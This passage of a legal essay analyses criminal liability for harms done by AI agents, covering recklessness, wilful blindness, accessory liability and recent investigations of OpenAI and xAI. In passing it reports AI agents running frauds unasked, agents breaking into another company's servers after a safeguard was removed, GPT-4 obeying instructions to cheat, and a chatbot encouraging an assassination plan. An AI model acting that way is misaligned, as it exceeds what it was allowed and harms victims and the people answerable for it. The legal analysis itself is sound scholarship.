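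Experts in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning that drivers cannot leave control to Autopilot. At the time, US regulators were investigating Tesla's driver-assistance systems over at least 35 crashes and 17 deaths since 2016. Such figures could have helped show what Tesla knew, but the case was against the driver.

Both drivers made plea deals or declined to contest the charges, so neither case produced an appeal ruling on how far a person may rely on a machine. The drivers also had a clear duty to keep watching. The user of an AI agent usually has no such duty, and the agent would be of little use if someone had to supervise every step. The comparison is closer when the software asks the user to approve each payment or message and the user clicks "yes" without reading. A user who notices that one of the first ten payments was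 fraudulent, then approves a hundred unread, is acting quite like a driver who looks away from the road.

### Which offences accept recklessness

Proving that a person was reckless achieves nothing if the offence requires intention or knowledge. The offences most relevant to AI agents vary widely.

| Offence | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|
| Manslaughter (Model Penal Code) | Yes, as to causing death |
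| Gross negligence manslaughter (England) | Yes, but the prosecution need not prove awareness of the risk |
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Yes, if the conduct may put someone in danger of death or serious injury; no one has to be hurt |
| Inflicting grievous bodily harm, section 20 (England) | Yes, as to some harm |
| Criminal damage and arson (England) | Yes, as to damage to tangible property |
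| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Only as to damage; the access must be intentional |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 (UK) | Only as to impairing a computer or data; the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised |
| CFAA (a)(2)(C) and Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | No |
| Mail and wire fraud (US federal law) | No; the defendant must intend to defraud |
| Theft (England) | No; the defendant must be dishonest and intend to deprive the owner permanently |

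Recklessness is often enough for criminal liability for injury and physical damage, but much less often for the harms that agents cause online. In English law, for example, changing the contents of a computer does not count as damage unless it impairs the computer's physical condition (Criminal Damage Act 1971, section 10(5)). So if an agent wipes a company's files, a reckless user has not committed criminal damage, but might have if the agent had made the computer overheat until it failed.

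These limits make little difference for a user who ordered a crime, since intention satisfies any offence that accepts recklessness. They matter a great deal in the pyramid case because mail and wire fraud require intent to defraud, and recklessness about what the agent might do is not enough. Krook's conclusion that the user is not liable may therefore still be right for those offences, even if the user was reckless.

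OpenAI would benefit from the same gap. A jury could find that someone at the company recklessly restarted the tests, but the basic hacking offences require intentional access. If the agents had disabled a hospital's equipment and killed a patient, prosecutors could have considered manslaughter, provided someone had been aware of a risk of death.

### The case for objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to solve such problems by replacing subjective fault with objective standards. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use an AI program. They would also presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

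Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards exist to protect human liberty. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court required proof of a subjective state of mind before a state could punish someone for online threats, because people might otherwise stop saying lawful things for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to it. They also argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using a program in place of a human.

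This is a good argument about compensation, and its two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mostly about civil liability. A company that publishes a chatbot's false accusation can pay damages without anyone judging it morally culpable. The argument is much weaker when the consequence is prison, because the defendant is then a person whose liberty is at stake. *Counterman* itself settled on recklessness, which still requires awareness of the risk.

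A manager whose human assistant secretly commits fraud is not personally guilty of it merely because a reasonable manager would have supervised the assistant better. Convicting a manager of fraud on that basis when the assistant is an AI agent would create a stricter rule for AI rather than close a loophole created by replacing people with programs. The argument that the law treats the two unequally is stronger for companies, which can be guilty through their employees' crimes.

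*Caldwell* is another reason for caution, since its objective test of recklessness led English courts to convict two children who had not understood what they were doing. Punishing a large AI developer for a grossly careless release is far less unfair, because the developer has specialists, test results and time to consider them. An offence of negligence limited to such developers would be easier to defend than a general rule for everyone who uses an agent.

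### Fault in the decision to deploy

Gervais and Nay keep the subjective standard but look for a guilty mind in the decision to deploy the agent rather than at the moment it breaks the law. A developer who releases a system into finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards, knowing that it pursues its goals persistently, may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the precise harm.

This has a clear advantage over attributing the agent's purposes to its user. Someone did decide to release the agent, and a court can examine what that person knew, what safeguards were available and why the person omitted them. It also fits ordinary criminal law, under which someone who carelessly sets something dangerous in motion can be liable even if they are asleep when it does harm.

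Deployment often involves several decisions. One team trains the model, another removes a safeguard for a test, and a third restarts the test after an incident. The recklessness may lie in the restart rather than the original release, as it arguably did at OpenAI on 7 July. A prosecutor would have to identify which decision created the unjustified risk and show that the person who made that decision was aware of the risk. An ordinary user may deploy an agent just by typing a sentence, and the less the user knows about agents, the weaker that sentence is as evidence of the risks they chose to take.

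Focusing on the earlier decision to deploy an agent also does not change the definition of an offence, so a reckless deployment is still not wire fraud. Gervais and Nay partly recognise this, since they suggest new endangerment offences that would punish people for creating unjustifiable risks before any harm occurs. They also warn against stretching the fault element too far and would leave much AI-related harm to civil liability and regulators. Their approach is most useful under existing law when an agent has injured someone or damaged physical property, because a reckless decision to deploy it can already be enough for an offence in those cases.

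## Wilful blindness

A person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is wilfully blind. If the offence requires knowledge of that fact, many courts treat the person as having known it. A typical example is a courier who suspects that a sealed box contains drugs and avoids looking inside. A user can behave similarly by giving an AI agent a vague goal and leaving its reports unread, and a developer can do so by choosing not to monitor its agents.

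### Global-Tech and the copied deep fryer

The leading American statement of the doctrine comes from a civil patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer designed by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for American patents but did not tell him that its product was a copy, and he did not find SEB's patent. When Pentalpha sold its fryers to an American company for resale, SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing infringement, which requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent.

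The Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is "a high probability that a fact exists" and take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. That test made it too easy for SEB to prove its case, because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and a defendant can disregard a risk without making any effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. It had withheld information from its lawyer, and the Court could think of no reason for doing so except to be able to plead ignorance later.

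Both requirements separate wilful blindness from recklessness, which needs only awareness of an unjustified risk. A courier who sees a 20% chance that the box contains drugs may be reckless, while one who thinks drugs are very likely and refuses an offer to look inside is wilfully blind. The usual reason for treating the second courier like someone who knows is that the two are equally blameworthy. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) adds the practical reason that business defendants could otherwise arrange their own "plausible deniability".

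The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Supreme Court had never allowed wilful blindness to substitute for actual knowledge before its ruling on induced patent infringement. It suggested that the ruling might set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### The Model Penal Code and English law

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Simons considers it misleading to call this the Code's version of wilful blindness, as courts often do, because the section does not require the person to avoid learning the truth. Someone who thinks a suitcase probably contains drugs, but has no chance to check, has knowledge under the Code without being wilfully blind.

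The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams described a wilfully blind person as someone who becomes suspicious and then "deliberately omits to make further enquiries" because they wish to remain ignorant. He added that courts should apply the doctrine only to defendants whose suspicion came very close to actual knowledge.

| Rule | How strongly the person must suspect the fact | What the person must do to avoid learning it |
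|---|---|---|
| *Global-Tech* | Believe that it is highly probable | Take deliberate steps |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.02(7) | Be aware that it is highly probable, and not believe it false | Nothing |
| English rule, as Williams put it | Have a suspicion that comes close to knowledge | Deliberately not ask |

None of these rules gives a percentage. Simons infers from the Code's official commentary that a "high probability" means more than 50%.

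The doctrine also has two limits that matter for AI agents. First, it can substitute for knowledge but not for intention. In British hacking law, for example, prosecutors could use it to prove that a defendant knew access was unauthorised, but not that the defendant intended to gain access. Second, Simons reports that courts have applied it only to circumstances, such as what is in a box, and not to results, such as a death.

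### Sarch's argument

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the subject again and to avoid discussing it with the engineers. The tests are fraudulent. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, saying that he had only suspected it would not help him.

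Sarch compares two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, one knowing the incriminating fact and the other wilfully ignorant of it. Most federal courts assume that the two are always equally blameworthy. Sarch thinks they are equally blameworthy only if the ignorance involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself" (quoted in Webster 2021).

The review *Knowledge by Any Other Name* sets out the argument in two steps. First, a person foresees that a planned act may be criminal, knows they could check without undue harm, and wrongly decides not to. Later, they recklessly go ahead. Recklessness alone is less blameworthy than knowledge, but the earlier failure to check can make up the difference.

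Whether wilful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge depends on how hard it was to check and why the person did not. Simons recounts another of Sarch's examples, in which a drug company decides not to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less blameworthy than one that knows its drug will harm those few. The car executive had no comparable excuse, and neither would someone who could have read an AI agent's report in a minute.

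The main objection to the doctrine is that courts are convicting people without the knowledge that the statute requires. Justice Kennedy wrote in his *Global-Tech* dissent that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge", and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover conduct that merely resembles what it forbids. He noted that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine largely unnecessary, because a jury can treat efforts to avoid the truth as evidence that the defendant actually knew it.

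Sarch accepts that courts have not fully answered the objection that judges are making law. Where necessary, Sarch would have legislatures write the doctrine into statutes, as Minnesota has done for certain environmental crimes. Legislation answers that objection, but not the doubt about whether juries can apply the test, since they might convict someone who was merely incurious. Simons supports the doctrine in principle, but would have courts narrow it sharply or, preferably, suspend it until research shows that people can apply it accurately and fairly.

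### Giving a vague goal in order not to know

Suppose the user in the pyramid case had said, "Make me lots of money, and don't bother me with the details." The second clause looks like a deliberate step to avoid learning something, but an ordinary user has no reason to think fraud highly probable. There is also nothing yet to learn, because the agent has not chosen its means. Sarch's executive avoided learning about a fraud that was already under way, whereas this user is ignorant of a future event, which is closer to the results that courts have left outside the doctrine.

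The instruction matters more once the scheme is running, because there is then a fact to discover. A user who comes to suspect that fact may be relying on the earlier instruction to avoid finding out.

Wilful blindness could also change the outcome for the user who knows that nine of the agent's last ten runs ended in fraud. Nine in ten is less than practical certainty, but it is a high probability on any reading. If the user also tells the agent to report only its total profit and delete everything else, the user arguably meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test as soon as the agent starts cheating people.

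Mail and wire fraud require intent to defraud, which wilful blindness alone cannot establish, but Simons lists fraud among the crimes to which federal courts have applied the doctrine. Wilful blindness can establish that the defendant knew customers were receiving false statements. The jury must then decide whether the defendant meant to profit from the deception, which is an easy inference if the defendant kept the business going for the money.

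### The delegation experiments

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the cheating to a machine. Their 13 experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

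In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a simple program. One group of delegators wrote a rule for each number, another chose a set of past reports to train the program on, and a third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and the results were very similar.

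| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the program explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose its training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

These results suggest that people are more willing to cheat if they do not have to state it explicitly. The size of the effect partly reflects the method, since the dial made it easy to be slightly dishonest and Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

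In another experiment, closer to the way people use AI agents, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for a human and for a language model. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." By the participants' own classification, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. The 15% honesty rate is therefore a poor guide to how people write prompts.

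The delegates differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. They then repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross.

| Instruction to cheat fully | Human delegates who complied | GPT-4 |
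|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models also mostly complied. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the prompt expressly prohibiting misreporting. All four models are now old, so these rates do not describe current agents. The human results are still relevant because they show that human delegates often refuse to comply.

As to motive, the experiments support the idea that people like to benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. They are not evidence of wilful blindness, because no one measured whether participants avoided information. Many probably knew what would happen, since in a separate check the most common prediction of what each set of training data would produce was correct. Participants who set the dial to "maximize profit" had no honest way to earn more, because the die had already been rolled. But a user who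 asks an agent to make money leaves it many lawful options, so the same instruction is much weaker evidence of what the user expects.

Three papers from 2026 build on these findings without repeating the experiments. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* cites them, but its mathematical model assumes that delegation does not change how uncomfortable immoral behaviour feels, so it cannot confirm them. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes that delegating to AI can also make people more generous or cooperative in some settings. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* looks at how others judge the person who delegates. Participants considered an unfair division of money less acceptable when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it. A user who leaves the choice of means to a machine may therefore feel less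 guilty, but others, including a jury, may not judge the user any less harshly.

### Developers that do not look

A developer can remain ignorant by skipping tests, keeping no logs or leaving its agents unwatched. Skipping a test is the least likely of these to amount to wilful blindness. Suppose a test would have shown that an agent commits fraud in 2% of its runs. A developer that ran the test would know of the risk, but not that any particular run was fraudulent. A developer that skipped the test cannot be treated as knowing more than it would have learned from the result. Logs and live monitoring show what an agent has done, so a developer that switches them off may be avoiding the fact that the prosecution has to prove.

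A developer's reason for switching off an AI agent's logs also matters. Some federal appeals courts require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, while others do not. A developer that keeps no logs because its hospital customers want their patients' records to stay private is in a very different position from one that deletes logs after a manager writes, "If we keep these, we'll have to answer for them." A start-up that never got round to keeping logs has been careless, but it has not deliberately avoided learning what its agent did.

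Sarch (2017) argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that the wilful blindness doctrine fails to cover people who recklessly allow their own ignorance to continue. Sarch's proposed principle, which courts have not adopted, would let them treat some of these people as if they had known. It might apply to a developer that repeatedly leaves risky runs unmonitored without wanting to stay ignorant.

The greatest obstacle for prosecutors is the requirement of a high probability. A developer may suspect that its agents sometimes misbehave without believing that a particular agent is probably defrauding customers or breaking into another company. If an agent breaks the law in one of every 1,000 tasks, as in the earlier example, its developer has no reason to think any given task is criminal, but it can be almost certain that 10,000 tasks include a crime. A prosecutor might argue that the developer deliberately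 avoided confirming that some crime had occurred. But if courts accepted such a general description, almost any large developer that chose not to read all its logs could be guilty of offences that require knowledge. Courts are more likely to ask what the developer believed about the specific conduct charged.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, also doubts that general awareness is enough to convict a developer. It says liability is more likely if a developer ignores repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm. It draws on *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. But the question in that case was whether Knoller knew she was endangering life, not whether she knew the dogs would kill someone that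 day. A long record of similar incidents with AI agents would likewise be better evidence of recklessness than of wilful blindness.

OpenAI did not run the monitors that would have warned it before the Hugging Face intrusion. No published evidence suggests that it left them off to avoid learning of a break-in, or that anyone there thought a break-in at another company was highly probable. Wilful blindness could apply if an employee had seen signs on 12 July that agents were inside another company's servers and had told colleagues not to open the transcripts. Even then, it could only establish knowledge of what the agents were doing, and the basic American hacking offence also requires intentional access.

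### Unexplained profits

Suppose a user gives an agent $2,000 to buy and resell goods online. For five weeks it makes about $150 a week. In the sixth week it reports a profit of $14,000, almost all of it under "other income", and the user does not ask where the money came from. The agent has been taking payment for goods it does not have.

A user whose agent has already committed fraud could discover it by sending a single message, unlike a user who has only just set a vague goal. Whether the user is wilfully blind depends first on what they believed. There could be an innocent explanation, such as the agent finding a valuable painting in a box of junk. A user who never thought of fraud is not wilfully blind, even if any sensible person would have been suspicious.

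| What the user thinks and does | US federal courts | England |
|---|---|---|
| Never thinks of fraud | Not wilfully blind | Not wilfully blind |
| Thinks fraud possible but unlikely, and does not ask | Not wilfully blind | Probably not |
| Thinks fraud very likely, and does not ask | Uncertain | Wilfully blind, if the user wants to stay ignorant |
| Thinks fraud very likely, and tells the agent to stop listing its sources of income | Wilfully blind | Wilfully blind |

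The third row is uncertain because *Global-Tech* refers to "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, and staying silent does not seem to be an active effort. The federal appeals court in Chicago has nevertheless accepted that a person can avoid the truth purely mentally, by suppressing their own curiosity. The same court has also warned against punishing mere indifference. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), it held that a man who smuggled cash into Mexico, and had no need to know where it came from, was not wilfully blind to the drug dealing behind it merely because he did not ask.

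The agent's user is in a weaker position than Macias. People who run a business normally want to know how they made $14,000, at least so they can do it again, and they have to account for the income on a tax return. The court in *Macias* accepted that failing to ask may count as avoidance when the silence is unnatural. A prosecutor could argue that the user's silence was unnatural, particularly if the user had asked about every small loss in the previous five weeks.

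Wilful blindness is not itself a crime, so prosecutors would also need an offence that the user committed while wilfully blind, such as money laundering. 18 USC 1957 makes it an offence to move more than $10,000 of certain criminal proceeds through a bank, knowing that the money came from crime. The defendant need not know which crime, so a general suspicion helps the prosecution more here than in a hacking case. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires only that the defendant knew or suspected that the money came from crime, so prosecutors would not need to prove wilful blindness.

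The defence has a good reply, however, because money is the proceeds of crime only if someone committed a crime to get it. If the agent deceived the customers by itself while its user suspected nothing, there may have been no offence, and the $14,000 may not be criminal proceeds. The prosecution would have a stronger case over any sales made after the user began to suspect fraud but left the agent running, because the user could then be guilty of the fraud itself.

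## Helping or encouraging: developers as accessories

When a user uses an AI agent to commit a crime, prosecutors might charge the agent's developer as an accessory. The obstacle is proving fault, because an accessory must intend to help with the crime, or at least know about it, and most developers supply the same product to everyone.

### What makes someone an accessory

The act of encouragement can be slight. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the English Court of Appeal considered a man who hears that someone plans to kill his wife. Answering "oh goody" is enough encouragement. Krook compares this with Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion on the chatbot app Replika in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police caught Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle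 (Krook wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace). A friend who had sent those messages would probably have been an accessory, but no human at Replika chose the chatbot's words.

The fault requirement is stricter, and it varies between countries.

| Rule | What the helper must want or know | Must someone commit or attempt the crime? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, 18 USC 2(a) | Intend to facilitate the crime | Yes |
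| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(3) | Have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime | Yes |
| New York, criminal facilitation | Believe they are probably helping someone who intends a crime | Yes |
| England, accessory liability | Intend to help, knowing the facts that make the other person's conduct criminal | Yes |
| England, Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | Believe that the crime will happen and that their act will help | No |
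| French Criminal Code, article 121-7 | Knowingly help | Yes |

The difference matters when a seller knows about the crime but does not care. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), the English judge Patrick Devlin explained that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accessory even if he is interested only in the price. Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution would have to show that he wanted the murder to succeed. A developer that learns a customer's agent is defrauding pensioners but keeps the account open for the subscription fee is therefore at greater risk of criminal liability in England than in most of the United States.

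English law also does not require the helper to know every detail of the crime. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man had supplied cutting equipment that thieves used to break into a bank. To be guilty, he had to know that they planned that type of crime, but not which bank they would choose. Merely suspecting that they planned something illegal would not have been enough.

### Products with mostly lawful uses

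A developer rarely knows even that much about a particular user. Just Security compares two American prosecutions to show what else might reveal an intention to help. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited advertisements for prostitution to disguise them, coached advertisers in getting past the site's moderators and capped the number of reports they sent about child exploitation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx, by contrast, carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for anyone else, despite repeated warnings from officials. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove intent.

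Just Security draws three questions from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. The FedEx case is weak authority, since no court ruled on the company's guilt. But the questions are sensible, and the last two favor the developer of a general-purpose AI agent.

Detail is a less reliable guide to intent. A Backpage employee who rewrote an advertisement had to understand what it was for. An AI agent can write a different fraudulent email for each victim without anyone at the developer reading any of them. This help is at least as detailed as Backpage's, but it is much weaker evidence of what any human intended.

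Two recent US Supreme Court rulings make it hard to infer intention from general knowledge of misuse. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had done too little to remove the group, which they knew was using their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms recommended its posts in the same way as any other content. Liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

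In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun manufacturers of helping dealers sell weapons illegally to traffickers. It said the companies kept supplying dealers they knew to be dishonest, imposed too few controls and designed some guns to appeal to drug cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with, and the designs might also appeal to lawful buyers. Selling a product while knowing that some customers will misuse it does not by itself make a merchant an accessory to what they do.

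Both cases were civil. *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute about compensation, and the Court used criminal law only as a guide. *Smith & Wesson* applies more directly to criminal cases. Mexico's claim depended on showing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted federal crimes, so the Court applied the test a federal prosecutor would have to meet. Neither ruling binds state courts interpreting their own states' accessory laws. Both also concerned whether a complaint alleged enough to proceed, and a prosecutor with incriminating internal emails could allege much more.

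An AI developer also differs from a gun manufacturer in how much it can see and control after the sale. The manufacturer loses sight of a gun once it is sold, whereas a company that runs an agent on its own servers can often see what the agent is doing and stop it. A credible report about one account gives the company the specific knowledge that Mexico could not show gun manufacturers had. A company that then does nothing resembles FedEx, but it starts to resemble Backpage if its staff adjust the safeguards to keep the customer.

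The Justice Department has taken a similar view of neutral products. Just Security quotes an August 2025 speech on digital assets in which Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He added that the law is technology-neutral, so the same approach should apply to AI. But a speech about federal charging decisions does not bind the courts or state prosecutors.

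### The Winny case

Japan's courts faced this problem in the case of Isamu Kaneko, a University of Tokyo researcher who released the file-sharing program Winny free of charge in 2002. Winny let people exchange files anonymously, and two users put copyrighted works online with it. Prosecutors charged Kaneko with assisting them. The Kyoto District Court fined him 1.5 million yen in 2006, but the Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009 because he had not encouraged people to use Winny mainly for infringement.

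The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011 but thought the High Court's test too narrow. It held that someone who releases a program with both lawful and unlawful uses can be an accessory if they know of and accept a specific infringement that is about to happen, or if a more than exceptional share of users will very probably infringe and the provider knows and accepts this. The Court found that infringement was widespread enough to meet the second condition, since roughly 40% of the files in circulation were unlawful copies. But Kaneko had warned users not to exchange such files, and the majority was not satisfied that he had recognised and accepted infringement on that scale. One judge dissented.

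This test allows conviction on general knowledge only if misuse is common, whereas *Smith & Wesson* largely rules it out. Suppose one in every 1,000 users of an AI agent commits fraud with it. A developer with ten million users can be practically certain that thousands of them are criminals, but they are still an exceptional minority. Adding up the risks across all users makes sense for recklessness, but for accessory liability the proportion of criminal users matters more than their number, because it is better evidence of what the developer was trying to supply.

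Section 45 of England's Serious Crime Act is less clear on this point. A developer that is certain some users will commit fraud comes close to believing that an offence will happen and that its product will help. Its main protection might be section 50, which provides a defence for people who acted reasonably, for example by supplying a useful product with normal safeguards.

### When there is no crime to assist

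An accessory can be guilty even if nobody catches the perpetrator, but there must have been a crime. In the English case of *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signal and hit two pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving because he had reasonably relied on the signal. They convicted the conductor of aiding the offence, but the High Court quashed his conviction because the driver had committed no offence for him to aid.

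The developer in the pyramid case is in the same position as the conductor. If the user lacked the intent to defraud, the user did not commit fraud, and the AI agent cannot commit it, so the developer did not assist a crime, however careless it was. Liability under section 45 can arise even if nobody commits the offence, but the section does not fill this gap because, for an offence such as fraud, the developer must believe that the other person will have the necessary fault, be reckless about whether they will, or have that fault itself.

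That changes if the user discovers the fraud and keeps the scheme running. A developer that knows this and continues to run the agent could be an accessory to any further fraud, at least in England.

The Hugging Face intrusion offers even less scope for accessory liability, because OpenAI had no customer to assist. A prosecutor would first have to find an employee who had committed an offence, and then others who had helped.

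Krook suggests accessory or conspiracy charges for a user who orders an agent to commit a crime. The accessory charge fails because there is no perpetrator for the user to help or encourage, which is one more reason to treat the agent as the user's instrument. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so that charge is possible only if the agent hires a human who knows the plan and agrees to take part.

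### Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model

Gabriel Hallevy's second model is meant for agents that go further than anyone intended. It is based on an American rule that, as Kingston explains, normally applies to accomplices. Someone who helps with one crime is also liable for another that the perpetrator commits as its natural or probable consequence, if the helper knew that some criminal scheme was under way. Under Hallevy's model, programmers or users could be liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their program or how they used it.

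Kingston repeats Hallevy's example of a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that wrongly identified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine, which killed him. The example fits the rule poorly because nobody at the factory was committing a crime for the robot to exceed. In his original 2010 article, Hallevy deals with this by dividing the model in two. If the programmer or user had no criminal plan, they can be guilty only of a negligence offence. If they planned a crime and the AI system committed a further one, they are liable for the further crime as if they had intended it.

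Hallevy's model therefore adds no liability for the pyramid scheme or the Hugging Face intrusion, because neither began with a criminal plan and neither fraud nor hacking can be committed through negligence. The model matters only when someone orders one crime and the agent commits another. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal a company's customer list, and the agent also uses the list to blackmail the company. The model could make the user guilty of blackmail as well.

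English law would not reach that result on foresight alone. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foresight is evidence of intention but does not replace it. Krook relies on the earlier rule, citing *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1985), when he writes that the user's liability depends on whether they foresaw the further crime as a "possible" outcome. Jogee had shouted encouragement from outside a house while his friend, inside, stabbed the occupant to death. The jury convicted him of murder after the trial judge told them it was enough that he realised his friend might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that the law had taken "a wrong turn" in *Chan Wing-Siu*, and at a retrial a jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead.

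A user who thought the agent might turn to blackmail, but did not want it to, would therefore not be guilty of blackmail in England. A user who wanted it to blackmail the company if the list proved worthless would be guilty, because a conditional intention is enough. *Jogee* also left a broader rule for deaths, under which someone who joins in a violent crime can be guilty of manslaughter if it leads to a death and a reasonable person would have seen a risk of some harm. This could apply to Krook's bank robbery if one of the people the agent hired knowingly took part and killed a guard.

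The American rule survives in places. The Model Penal Code omitted it, and several state courts have rejected it. Minnesota, Kansas and Wisconsin have versions in their statutes. California abolished it for murder in a 2018 law but kept it for many other crimes. Federal appeals courts have long applied it, and in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court expressly left open whether they were right. (Australia and Hong Kong have kept the foresight test that England gave up.)

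Even in those places, applying the rule to an AI agent would be a new step. The rule makes one person liable for another person's further crime, and the agent is not a person. If the agent is an instrument, the ordinary rules for instruments apply. Under those rules, a burglar whose crowbar slips and injures a passer-by is not guilty of intentional wounding just because such accidents are foreseeable.

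### Florida and the university shooting

Florida is investigating whether an AI company could be an accessory to murder. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT beforehand which gun and ammunition to use, and when to go to campus to encounter more people.

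Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. The legal theory, set out in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, is that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime in Florida may be as responsible as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder", but he acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. OpenAI called the FSU shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility (Fortune, 2026).

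If Ikner is guilty, the case does not lack a perpetrator. But Uthmeier's comparison, like Ohm's substitution of an employee for the AI agent, is flawed because it adds a person who knew what was happening. Even if the messages made the plan obvious, prosecutors would still need to show that someone at OpenAI knew of it and intended to help. They have subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, and the names of its managers and ChatGPT staff. These records could show what employees knew in general, but they would establish an intention to assist this shooting only if they led prosecutors to someone who had seen the messages and chosen to let the help continue.

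Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. In late September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, described the criminal side as a probe into possible charges. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues in separate civil suits over the shooting that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. That argument is weaker for AI agents, which perform tasks as well as provide information.

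### France, X and Grok

French prosecutors are investigating the social network X and its chatbot, Grok, made by the related company xAI. The inquiry began in January 2025 with complaints about X's algorithm. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, reports that it later expanded to Grok's posts questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In early 2026 prosecutors added sexualised images of women and children that Grok had produced at users' request.

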